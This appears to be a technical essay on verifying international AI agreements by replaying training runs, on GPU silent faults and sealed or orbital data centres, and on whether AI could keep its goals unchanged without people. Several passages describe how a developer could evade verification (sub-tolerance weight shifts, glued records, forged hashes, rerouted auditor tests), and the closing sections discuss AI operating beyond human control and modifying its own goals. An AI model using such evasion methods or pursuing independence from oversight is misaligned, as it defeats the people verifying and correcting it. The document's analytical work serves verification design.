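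The inspections look manageable for very large runs. If the world had ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an NVIDIA H100, Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

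Shavit expects hardware noise to make two runs of the same training diverge, so the replay has to match only within a tolerance. A failed check leads to an investigation before any verdict. The hashes, however, have to match exactly. Shavit suggests that the AI chip itself could calculate them with little overhead, but if the chip gets one wrong, the developer will have no weights that match it, much like a company whose log contains a miscalculated hash.

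### Making different GPUs agree

Srivastava and colleagues try to eliminate the tolerance, even when the two sides use different types of GPU. Both sides calculate with more digits than they need and round the result after each layer of the model. This removes most differences, but two nearly equal results can still round differently if they fall on opposite sides of a halfway point. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3.

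The developer records whether a value was rounded up or down only when it is near the halfway point between two rounded values, and the verifier copies that choice. Copying the direction for every value would cause new errors. If the developer's GPU gets 3.0001 and the verifier's gets 2.9999, both should round to 3, but a verifier who copied the developer's "down" would round 2.9999 to 2.

In the experiments, the calculations used 64 bits, and the results were rounded to 32. An image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million each came out identical on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The language model's rounding record filled about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for a copy of the weights. The verifier needed only about 20 of the recorded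 choices per step. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to training spread over many machines.

They also describe how to settle a dispute between the developer and the verifier. Each side combines the hashes of its checkpoints into a root hash, as Certificate Transparency logs do with certificates. If the roots differ, the two sides compare the hashes below them and follow the mismatch down. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten rounds are enough to find the first stretch of training on which they disagree. A judge with little computing power can then repeat that stretch and penalise the developer for incorrect training or the verifier for a false alarm.

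A silent fault on either side could thus get an honest party punished. The judge would learn whose numbers were wrong but not why.

### What reports on AI agreements say about hardware errors

More recent plans for international agreements also use replay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines it with tests meant to expose invented records. One test requires that the weights never change abruptly. Like the rule of checking the largest updates, this could flag a developer whose only problem was a bad chip.

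Another danger is a "glued" record, in which a developer joins parts of different training runs and presents them as one. Every stretch replays correctly except those at the joins, so random sampling will probably miss them. Baker and colleagues recommend instead testing every stretch with checks that need little computation. If a verifier replays a join, the failure looks like a silent fault, because the stretches on both sides replay correctly.

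In their discussion of repeating a model's answers, Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare and advise repeating the computation. They give a rate of 1 to 30 soft (transient) memory errors per billion device-hours. ByteDance's training jobs had about 510 incidents of silent corruption per billion GPU-hours, at least 17 times as many, and all of them were recurring faults. Repeating the computation works well for an error in the verifier's replay, but if the error happened in the original run, every correct repetition will disagree with the developer's record.

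Cankaya argues that a full record of a run's conditions removes "plausible deniability" and turns verification into a pass or fail. I find this convincing for rounding differences, but a provider with a real fault rate of 510 per billion GPU-hours could still plausibly blame a failed check on hardware, and would have some honest failures to explain.

### What exact replay took at ByteDance

ByteDance's experience shows that a large developer can make training repeatable, but that the record must contain many details. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on five network layouts, and the loss differed by up to about 0.01 within 100 steps. The layout can also change unintentionally, because the communication software may choose another route for combining the gradients when a network card fails or a connection slows down. A different route changes the order in which the gradients are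 added.

The researchers trained on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs that included a faulty one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs changed the loss more than including the faulty one did, because the software divides up and combines operations differently at different scales. So a verifier who reruns a job on a smaller cluster cannot tell from the loss whether the original hardware was faulty.

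ByteDance's solution was to prevent the software from adapting its computations. Its engineers fixed the method and number of channels for combining gradients, switched off automatic tuning of matrix multiplications, and rewrote operations whose results depended on timing. The system records the order of messages between GPUs and repeats it in a replay. These settings also apply during the original training, because a verifier cannot add them afterwards.

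The change of less than 0.01 per cent in the time per step amounts to less than 15 minutes on a 100-day run. The figure excludes the engineers' work and applies to replay on the same type of GPU, so the verifier needs matching hardware. It is still far below the 20 to 40 per cent that Srivastava and colleagues needed for different types, and a large developer would find it hard to argue that repeatable training is too expensive.

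The verifier may need fewer GPUs than the developer. ByteDance's diagnostic tool, SDCHunter, runs fewer copies of the model but keeps the layout within each copy unchanged. If a job used 40 copies on 250 GPUs each, a verifier could in principle do the same with only 250 GPUs, by calculating the copies' gradients one after another and adding them in the recorded order. Repeating an hour of the original run would then take at least 40 hours.

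A training run like Meta's for Llama 3 is also interrupted several times a day and may restart on different machines each time. The record has to include each interruption and any change of machines, or the training that follows may not replay exactly.

### How often an honest run would fail

Suppose exact replay works, and a verifier checks a 100-day run on 10,000 GPUs in stretches of one hour. Each stretch takes 10,000 GPU-hours. At the rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours from ByteDance's training jobs, the chance of a silent fault in any one stretch is about:

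10,000 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent

The chance of at least one fault grows quickly with the number of stretches. If the verifier's GPUs fail as often as the developer's, the replay doubles the expected number of faults:

| One-hour stretches replayed | At least one fault in the original | At least one fault in the original or the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 64% |
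| 500 | 92% | 99% |

Even if a verifier replays only 100 stretches, about 4 per cent of the run, an honest developer would more likely than not have a mismatch to explain.

Shorter stretches do not change this, because the risk depends on total GPU-hours. Replaying 6,000 stretches of one minute carries the same risk as replaying 100 of one hour. Shorter stretches also require more frequent checkpoints, which take far more storage. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, hourly checkpoints of a 100-day run would fill 12 petabytes, and checkpoints every minute would fill 720 petabytes.

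The estimate could be too low or too high. The true fault rate was probably higher, because AEGIS did not check every calculation. But rounding may remove a small error before it reaches the weights, and the replay would then still match. The estimate also treats faults as independent, although the 18 incidents came from only 13 GPUs. Clustering on a few machines makes a sample more likely to contain either no faults or several.

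At least a fault does not spoil the later stretches, since the checkpoints after it already contain its effects.

### Strict matching, tolerance and repeated replay

The verifier's simplest policy is to accuse the developer after any mismatch. With 100 stretches, the verifier would accuse an honest developer 64 per cent of the time. But it would also catch any cheating within the stretches it replays, since changing a single bit causes a mismatch.

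An auditor who uses a tolerance ignores small errors. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents had visible effects. If the other 15 were within the tolerance, the chance of a false accusation would fall to about 16 per cent. It would be lower still if the developer had noticed the visible faults and repeated those steps, as most developers would.

But allowing small differences can also hide deliberate changes. A dishonest developer could shift the weights by slightly less than the tolerance every hour, always in the same direction. Each replay starts from the already shifted checkpoint, so no single check reveals the total. Over 2,400 hours the developer could make up to 2,400 such shifts, although training might undo some of them.

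Alternatively, the verifier can keep the strict match but repeat each failed stretch on other machines, as with a model's answers. This removes nearly all false accusations caused by faults in the verifier's own hardware, and an honest run of 100 stretches would need only about one extra replay. It does not reduce the 40 per cent chance of a fault in the original run.

To reduce that, the verifier can accuse only after several confirmed mismatches. An honest developer would have three or more in 100 stretches only 1.5 per cent of the time. The price is that someone who cheats rarely will often escape, as this comparison shows for a developer who altered 24 of the 2,400 hours:

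| When the verifier accuses | Honest developer accused | Cheating developer accused |
|---|---|---|
| After any mismatch | 64% | 87% |
| After a mismatch larger than the tolerance | Up to 16% | Rarely more often, if each change is small |
| After a mismatch that a second replay confirms | 40% | 78% |
| After three confirmed mismatches | 1.5% | 19% |

Replaying more of the run helps. If the verifier replayed 500 stretches, a fifth of the training, with a limit of seven confirmed mismatches, it would catch the same developer about 65 per cent of the time and accuse an honest one less than 2 per cent of the time.

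For high-stakes agreements, confirmed mismatches plus a limit seem the best of these rules, provided the verifier investigates every mismatch below the limit. A tolerance makes sense mainly when exact replay is impossible.

### What a developer who blames hardware should have to show

The verifier must first establish how much of the run the hardware-fault excuse covers. Suppose a fault occurs ten minutes into a one-hour stretch between checkpoints. If the developer logged a hash of the weights after every step, the verifier can confirm the first ten minutes. It cannot check the remaining 50, because they started from corrupted weights that nobody saved. The verifier cannot recover those weights by trying out bit flips, as Ayer did with a log's hash, because one bad gradient can change most of a model's weights. A real fault early in a stretch could therefore hide almost an hour of forbidden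 training. More frequent checkpoints would shorten that time.

For some rules, the verifier can count this time as unverified without deciding whether anyone cheated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a violation. The run in the example would have about 12 faults. If each left half an hour unverified on average, that would be 60,000 of the run's 24 million GPU-hours, or 0.25 per cent. This is too little to hide another large training run, but it might be enough to teach the model something harmful. A rule about the content of the training therefore needs stronger evidence.

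The best evidence is a record of where the calculation first went wrong. SDCHunter's hashes of the data passing between a model's stages could provide one. If the hashes from the first four stages match those from the replay but the fifth stage's do not, the model was probably working on the declared data when something failed in the fifth stage. Secretly swapping the data would normally change the results from the first stage onwards. Hashing slowed the training of a 150-billion-parameter model by 3.75 per cent on 128 GPUs and 1.14 per cent on 512.

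A dishonest developer could calculate the correct hashes for the first four stages separately and write them into the log. The evidence is much stronger if the developer does not control the logging. Baker and colleagues suggest putting devices on the network cables to record random samples of the traffic between servers. Investigators would also need the trusted cluster to report at least which step and which operation differed, rather than only a pass or a fail.

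The developer should then be able to name the GPU and produce it. Shavit's plan includes a register of who owns each chip, and a developer could also be required to keep faulty chips until the audit ends. If the GPU fails when the verifier gives it the same work, the excuse becomes much more credible. A pass proves little, because some of the faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues studied made errors too rarely to fail on demand. If the verifier always required the GPU to fail again, it would wrongly find against honest developers whose GPUs rarely make errors.

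Evidence from before the audit can fill part of that gap. A developer who monitors its chips will have alarms, repair tickets and engineers who remember replacing the GPU, and Baker and colleagues recommend interviewing staff separately to look for inconsistencies. A fault report is much stronger evidence if the developer filed it before the verifier chose which parts of the run to replay. Someone who wanted such a report for each of 24 altered hours would have to file 24 false reports on top of about 12 genuine ones, tripling the run's apparent fault rate.

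## Data centres that no one can repair

A developer can hand a suspect GPU to a verifier only if someone can reach the GPU. Microsoft has run servers in a sealed container on the seabed, and Google and SpaceX plan to run AI chips on satellites. AI clusters on land break down often, and nobody can replace a broken part on the seabed or in orbit.

### One GPU in nine kept in reserve at Meta

Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account, reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while the cluster trained the company's Muse Wonder models. Later changes, including firmware fixes, raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

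The Llama 3 run had one interruption per 46,000 GPU-hours, including planned ones. Unless Meta has changed what it counts, the interruption rate per GPU is about the same as before, so larger jobs stop more often. At one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 32 minutes.

The GPUs in Prometheus work in groups of 72, and a single failure could halt a whole group. Meta therefore keeps eight of the 72 as spares that can take over immediately, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register. The job still stops when a GPU fails, but it restarts sooner. Meta also trains several copies of the model in parallel, so a failure stops only one copy while the others repeat the affected step and continue training.

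The summary also says that more than 11 per cent of the cluster's GPUs are idle or have failed. Eight out of 72 is 11.1 per cent, so this figure is the size of the reserve and doesn't show how many of the spares have already failed.

ServerNews also reports about 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, down from about 1,000 early on. Meta's figure of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours would mean only about four a day for the same number of GPUs. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of interruption.

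Engineers can fix many problems without touching the hardware. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, writes that most fixes for large clusters arrive as firmware and software. But remote fixes still need people. In one case, a check stopped an automatic update because too many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, so engineers excluded them from the check and resumed the update.

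### How many GPUs fail in a year

The Llama 3 run gives a rough idea of how many spares a sealed AI data centre would need. As Shilov, in *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, reports, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Meta's failure table attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, or 220 in all. Over a full year, that would be:

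220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9 per cent of the GPUs

However, the share of GPUs that need replacing is probably well below 9 per cent, because the table counts every interruption. Some GPUs work again after a restart, and one bad GPU can interrupt a job several times. In Meta's later job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions. The table also leaves out any GPUs that failed while they were not part of the job, which would raise the share somewhat.

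The difference matters a great deal if nobody can replace them. Suppose a sealed data centre used Meta's groups of 72, with 64 GPUs working, and idle spares failed as often as busy GPUs:

| GPUs lost per year | Time until an average group has fewer than 64 left | GPUs to install for every 100 still needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 15 months | 160 |
| 3% | 3.9 years | 116 |
| 1% | 12 years | 105 |

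These estimates assume a constant failure rate. If wear makes failures more common over time, the spares will run out sooner.

### Microsoft's servers on the seabed

The best-known test of running a data centre without repairs is Microsoft's Project Natick. In 2018 the company lowered a sealed steel cylinder of servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, and left it there for just over two years. By Microsoft's count, six of the 855 servers failed (0.7 per cent), compared with eight of 135 (5.9 per cent) in a parallel test on land. The failure rate on the seabed was about one-eighth of the rate on land.

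Microsoft's engineers suggested two reasons. They had filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, which causes less corrosion than the oxygen and moisture in ordinary air, and nobody was inside to bump the parts. The test cannot show which mattered more, because both differences were present throughout.

With only 14 failures in total, the failure rate on land could plausibly have been anywhere from three to 24 times the rate at sea. Even the low end suggests that a sealed data centre might lose fewer machines than one that technicians visit, so the 9 per cent estimate from Llama 3 may be too high for a sealed data centre.

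The result is weak evidence about silent faults. At Alibaba's rate of 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, and assuming two processors per server, Microsoft should have expected fewer than one faulty processor in the cylinder. The servers also did not spend months training AI models on GPUs, the work during which ByteDance's GPUs developed their faults.

### What a proton beam did to Google's AI chips

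Google's Project Suncatcher is a plan for groups of solar-powered satellites that carry TPUs and exchange data by laser. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, assume a five-year mission. They expect each chip, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or 750 rad over the mission.

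To see whether the chips could survive this, the researchers placed a working TPU in a proton beam while it ran memory tests, calculation tests and a language model. These were the results, converted to the expected dose in orbit:

| Effect on the chip | Dose in the test | Equivalent in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error while running a model | One per 17 rad | About 9 a year |
| Memory error that ECC detected but could not repair | One per 44 rad | 3 or 4 a year |
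| System crash | One per 5,000 rad | One in 33 years |
| First irregularities in memory from the total dose | 2,000 rad | After 13 years |
| Permanent failure from the total dose | None by 15,000 rad | None in 100 years |

The high-bandwidth memory, stacked next to the processor, was the first part affected by the total radiation dose, but only at almost three times the dose of the whole mission. Most of the silent errors came from the chip's logic circuits and the small memory built into them. The computer that controls the TPUs was more likely to crash than the TPUs. Its processor and memory would each cause a crash or restart about once every three years.

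Nine silent errors a year is about one per 1,000 hours of operation. ByteDance had one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so the rate in orbit would be about 2,000 times as high. The comparison is rough because the chips were different and ByteDance did not check every calculation.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip serving users at one answer per second would produce about one error per three million answers, which they consider likely to be acceptable. They leave the effect on training for further study. A training job on 10,000 such chips would have a silent error about every six minutes.

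Unlike the faults at ByteDance, these errors are transient, so repeating the calculation normally gives the right result. A training system in orbit would have to repeat calculations constantly. Otherwise, an auditor who replayed 10,000 chip-hours of an honest run on healthy hardware would find about ten errors. At ByteDance's rate, the same number of chip-hours would have a 0.5 per cent chance of containing an error.

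Radiation would also weaken one way of telling faults from cheating. On the ground, an honest provider's mismatches should keep coming from the same few defective devices. Radiation hits every chip, so in orbit honest mismatches would be spread across the whole fleet, as a cheating provider's might be. A verifier could instead check whether mismatches are more common when the satellites pass through stronger radiation, but it would need a trustworthy record of the dose.

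Spacecraft designers often use radiation-hardened chips, and SpaceX's Starlink satellites contain some. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for AI because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. It relies instead on error correction, or on detecting errors and recovering from them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including ECC, regularly searching memory for flipped bits, repeating critical calculations, saving checkpoints and checking the output. It also suggests that the software save checkpoints and search memory more often when radiation is high.

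### AI hardware in orbit by December 2026

A few AI chips are already in orbit. In November 2025, the American company Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100, which *Space-CIM* (2026) describes as the first H100 used in space. The chip ran Google's Gemma model and trained a very small language model on Shakespeare's works, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (凤凰网, 2026).

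Google launched its first Suncatcher prototype on 1 October 2026. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the satellite carries four TPUs and will test how they cope with the launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. At the end of the month, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first answer from a data-centre TPU in orbit, a haiku by the model Gemma 4.

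The satellite generates only about one kilowatt and runs one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. 凤凰网 attributes the time limit to cooling, while *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句* (杨, 2026) attributes it to the power supply. 杨 also describes measuring silent bit flips as a central aim of the mission and says Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027.

The prototype will need a long time to measure the rate of silent errors. At one per 1,000 hours, engineers should expect one in about 3,000 sessions of 20 minutes. Even if the satellite ran a session on every orbit, roughly 15 a day, that would take about 200 days. The mission could soon reveal an error rate far above the one in the beam test, but it would need years to confirm the predicted rate with any precision.

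Much larger projects are planned. In late November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for data centres in orbit, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that on 1 December NVIDIA presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space. Wall (2026) writes in *The heart of Starmind* that this version will go into SpaceX's Starmind satellites.

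### Why spares alone cannot deal with silent faults

On Earth, technicians replace Google's failed TPUs by hand. For data centres in space, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extra chips the simplest solution. This works well when a chip stops responding, because the failure is easy to notice and software can switch to a spare. But a chip that silently miscalculates stays in use until someone discovers the fault.

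Silent faults would use up few of the spares. ByteDance's AEGIS system found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about three per 1,000 GPUs per year. If 3 per cent of GPUs failed outright each year, silent faults would raise the number of spares needed by about a tenth.

Silent faults could do a lot of damage before anyone found them. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects one training step in 10,000 may corrupt ten or more checkpoints. A sealed data centre would therefore have to keep older checkpoints, or send copies elsewhere, so that training could restart from one saved before the fault.

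The spares may also be faulty. Circuits can age while idle, so a spare that passed every test at launch could give wrong results when it takes over. The operator should test each spare again before giving it real work.

### Why tests before launch miss ageing faults

Even thorough testing before an operator closes the container or launches the satellite can still miss many faulty chips. Burn-in caught only a quarter of ByteDance's faulty GPUs, and many of the others failed after about a year. To catch those beforehand, the burn-in would have to last about a year, which would also wear out the healthy GPUs.

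Google's beam test delivered five years of radiation in about six hours at the lowest intensity and in 45 seconds at the highest. The test therefore covers the effects of radiation, but not those of five years of heat and heavy use.

ByteDance's data also end about a year after the GPUs entered service, so they cannot show how many would develop faults in their second to fifth years. Zheng and colleagues expect such faults in any GPUs that do intensive training for long periods, but say the timing depends on the type of GPU, the cooling, the workload and the maintenance. All of these could differ in orbit.

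### What engineers can do from a distance

Engineers can find a silent fault and take the chip out of service without physical access. They can run comparisons like SDCHunter's remotely, then configure the software to stop using the faulty chip. ByteDance found 10 of the 23 GPUs in its SDCHunter study by running real training work as a test outside normal training, which a remote operator could also do.

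A sealed data centre can also check its results against identical chips on the ground. Only the inputs and hashes would have to travel, so even a slow connection could handle occasional checks. Comparing the chips in the container with each other might miss a fault that affected them all in the same way, for example because of the heat, but a comparison with chips on the ground would catch it.

Engineers can sometimes keep an ageing chip useful by slowing its clock or giving it only work that avoids the broken circuit. To do either, they must know what is wrong with the chip.

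Replay works less well for the rarest faults, which can take hundreds of millions of repetitions to confirm. On the ground, an operator who is unsure can replace the chip and send it to the manufacturer. In a sealed data centre, the operator has to either give up a chip that may be healthy or keep using one that may be faulty.

In orbit, radiation makes this choice harder. A healthy chip will make about nine silent errors a year on average, so the operator cannot remove every chip that makes one. Suppose a damaged chip makes nine more each year, for a total of 18. In a fleet of 10,000 healthy chips, about 50 would also reach 18 by chance. An operator who relied on error counts would therefore often pick the wrong chips, and engineers would have to repeat the suspicious work to see whether the same error came back.

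Each chip removed from service also leaves less hardware for finding the next faulty one. A comparison needs at least two groups of chips that can run the same job, and a third to settle a disagreement. If the data centre runs out of spares, it has to interrupt useful work to make these comparisons. If the software can only switch off whole servers, one faulty GPU in an eight-GPU server also takes seven healthy ones out of service.

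Remote tests also pass through the operator's own systems. A dishonest operator could send the auditor's test to a healthy chip and report the result as coming from the suspect one, or do the reverse to fake a hardware fault. Microsoft could raise its cylinder and examine the failed servers, but no one can examine a chip after its satellite has burned up in the atmosphere. An auditor who wanted independent evidence would have to install a recording device before launch, and that device would be exposed to the same radiation as the chips.

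## Whether an AI system could keep itself unchanged without people

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI systems could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Google's planned satellites, by comparison, have to work for five years. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such systems could run an institution that enforces a weapons ban, protects democracy, or carries out a dictator's wishes long after the dictator has died.

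Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and the successors want something else. Software doesn't have to die, but over such long periods even very rare hardware errors would add up. The argument that they would not spoil the system's goals depends on four premises:

- A computer can store the goals exactly.
- Machines can compare copies of the data and repair damaged ones.
- Machines can check each other's calculations.
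- Machines can replace worn-out hardware.

The claim that an AI model can be stored exactly is the easiest to accept, because its weights are a digital file that can be copied bit for bit. Nobody can identify which part of a present-day model holds its goals, but the whole file would contain them. Finnveden and colleagues likewise propose storing entire artificial minds, which could then judge situations that nobody had foreseen.

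### How spare copies repair a damaged file

Suppose three sites each keep a copy of the weights, and the correct hash is f3a9. Each site regularly recalculates the hash of its own copy. If site B gets 80d2, a second machine repeats the calculation, in case the first one miscalculated the hash. If the result is still wrong, site B fetches the file from site A, confirms that its hash is f3a9 and overwrites the damaged copy.

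The sites can repair the file even when every copy is damaged, provided they have a hash for each block. If the file has 1,000 blocks and each of the three copies has lost ten at random, the chance that some block is bad in all three is about one in 1,000.

Error-correcting codes need less space than full copies. Suppose three blocks contain the numbers 5, 9 and 12, and a fourth block stores their sum, 26. If a hash shows that the 9 is damaged, the computer can recover it by calculating 26 − 5 − 12. The fourth block increases the space used by a third, while a second copy of all three blocks would double it.

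The repairs have to come before the other copies fail too. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, modelled data kept on two disks:

| How the owner looks after the two copies | Chance of losing the data within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Never checks them | 79% |
| Checks them three times a year | 0.8% |
| Checks them three times a year, but one fault makes another ten times as likely | 7.8% |

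Better disks helped much less than regular checks. A disk that cost 14 times as much per byte reduced the expected number of unrecoverable bit errors over five years only from eight to six.

A calculation posted under the online summary of *AGI and Lock-in* extends the idea to a billion years. It assumes that about 1.5 in every 100 billion bits flip each day, and that the computer resets every bit daily to the majority value of its copies. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would end up with more than a million errors. With five, it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, in case of accidents such as earthquakes, brings the total to 25.

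The calculation assumes that each of the five sites has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its data on any day and takes one day to replace it. If the sites fail independently, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one of them has the data at all times over a billion years. But an event that destroyed all five sites once in a million years would happen about 1,000 times in that period. For a 99 per cent chance of survival, such events would have to happen less than once in 100 billion years, which is several times the age of the universe.

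Separate copies often depend on the same thing. Baker, Shah and colleagues describe a New York data centre that the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed. Its work moved to a backup site across the river, but chaos in the streets kept staff from getting there, and eventually the site could not keep running unattended. Losing a shared encryption key would also make every copy useless. *Correlated Failures* (2021) adds solar storms and ransomware to these threats, and calls the usual forecasts of storage reliability "wildly optimistic" because they leave out such events.

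In the storage model, an extra copy can multiply the expected time until the data is lost by about four million if faults are independent, but multiplies it by only ten if they are as closely linked as the model allows.

### How three machines can outvote a wrong answer

A stored file can be checked against its known hash, but there is no recorded correct answer for checking a new calculation. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed giving the same task to three identical machines and accepting the answer that at least two of them return.

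Suppose each machine errs with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three are wrong is *p*³. The vote therefore fails with a probability of at most:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three machines each err independently once in 1,000 tasks, at least two will err on the same task about three times in a million. The majority answer may be wrong less often than this, because two faulty machines may give different wrong answers. There is then no majority, and the machines can repeat the task.

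In a long calculation, the machines can vote on the result of each step so that errors don't build up. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the number of machines needed per step grows slowly with the length of the calculation, because each extra machine reduces the error rate by a roughly constant factor. Going from a million steps to a trillion takes about twice as many machines per step.

The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it errs with probability *e*, the formula in *Probabilistic Logics* becomes:

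*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

If the counter errs once in 10,000 votes, there are about 103 errors in a million votes, and the counter causes 100 of them. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) used three counters instead, each feeding one of the three machines that perform the next step. A faulty counter then spoils the input of only one machine, and the next vote corrects the result.

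A single faulty component at the last step can still spoil a correct result. Von Neumann solved this by carrying every message on a large bundle of wires and reading it as "yes" if nearly all of them were on, so a few bad wires make no difference. But if the voting components err at least one time in six, repeated votes bring the result closer to a coin toss.

### When the machines make the same mistake

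Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction depends on errors being independent. They consider this a fair assumption for small hardware errors and expect events that damage many machines at once to be easy to notice. A flaw in a chip's design or in a production batch fits neither case, because it could make thousands of chips return the same wrong value with no visible sign.

Zheng and colleagues concede that SDCHunter, the system that finds faulty GPUs at ByteDance, cannot resolve such a case by majority. They consider it unlikely because defective GPUs in their clusters are rare and occur independently. If it did happen, they would use machines known to be good and the manufacturer's diagnostic tools. An AI system that had run without people for a million years would have no outside manufacturer to consult, and any machine it trusted might have the same flaw.

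A small share of common errors is enough to cancel most of the benefit of voting. If each machine errs once in 1,000 tasks, the number of wrong results per million tasks is:

| Share of errors that all machines make together | Three machines | Five machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 102 | 100 |

Adding more machines hardly helps once most errors are shared. Using different chip designs would help more, since they are less likely to have the same flaw. But different designs can round differently, so healthy machines would produce different results unless the software made their outputs identical bit for bit.

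Machines of the same age also tend to wear out together. If wear raises each machine's error rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the vote's failure rate rises more than 9,000-fold, from three in a million to 2.8 per cent.

Voting can even make matters worse when machines break down completely. Lyons and Vanderkulk derived the survival odds for three machines that nobody repairs. For machines with an average life of ten years and a constant failure rate, their formula gives:

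| Time in service | One machine still works | At least two of three still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 97% |
| 5 years | 61% | 66% |
| 10 years | 37% | 31% |
| 20 years | 14% | 5% |

After about seven years, a single machine is better, because the vote needs two working machines. Lyons and Vanderkulk, who were thinking partly of computers in space, improved on this by dividing the computer into parts and voting on each part separately. With 67 parts, the computer's chance of still working after ten years rose from 37 to 95 per cent, for about 3.2 times as much equipment. Voting on separate parts delays the decline, but over longer periods the broken parts still need replacing.

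### How long a stock of spare chips would last

Suppose an AI system starts with 10,000 spare chips for every chip in use, and 1 per cent of the chips in use fail each year. If the spares never deteriorated, they would last a million years. If they too fail at a constant rate, the stock runs out far sooner:

| Stored chips that fail each year | Time until the spares run out |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 years |
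| 0.01% | 46,000 years |
| 0.1% | 6,900 years |
| 1% | 920 years |

In the last case, starting with ten times as many spares would add only about 230 years, because most of them would fail in storage. Integrated circuits have existed for less than 70 years, so nobody knows how many would survive centuries on a shelf.

To keep itself unchanged for millions of years, the system would need factories that could make new chips and replace their own tools, as well as a power supply and raw materials. The billion-year storage estimate assumes a working civilisation that provides electricity and new hardware. Finnveden and colleagues can assume that too, because they define AGI broadly enough to include the physical work. Their argument therefore shows that AI could do without people only if it could also run an industrial economy.

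New chips with different rounding could also change the system's behaviour even if its weights stayed the same. To avoid this, the system would have to keep making chips with the same arithmetic or imitate the old ones in software, as Cankaya's program does. Keeping the old design would also preserve its flaws.

### Changes that are not errors

A vote among copies of an AI system would not detect a change of goal that all the copies share. If three healthy copies read a persuasive argument for giving up their goal and all accept it, their vote is still unanimous, and no chip has miscalculated. Hashes would not help either. If the system learns by updating its weights, every update changes the hash, so a new hash shows that the weights have changed but not whether the goal has.

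Finnveden and colleagues note that error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but that correct processing can still change a system's goals. The system has to keep learning about the world to act competently, and this learning could change its goals if they are not separate from the rest of its knowledge, as seems true of humans. The concepts in a goal can also become unclear. For example, a system built to preserve democracy might have to decide whether digital minds can vote.

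A system might also change itself on purpose. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) expects advanced AI to modify its own goals as it learns, and perhaps to rebuild its software and hardware occasionally. The paper therefore looks for at least probabilistic guarantees that certain properties of the goals would persist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that an AI system may reinterpret its goals when it updates or replaces itself. But the paper also argues that people may learn that the original goals were wrong, and that preserving them perfectly would then be harmful.

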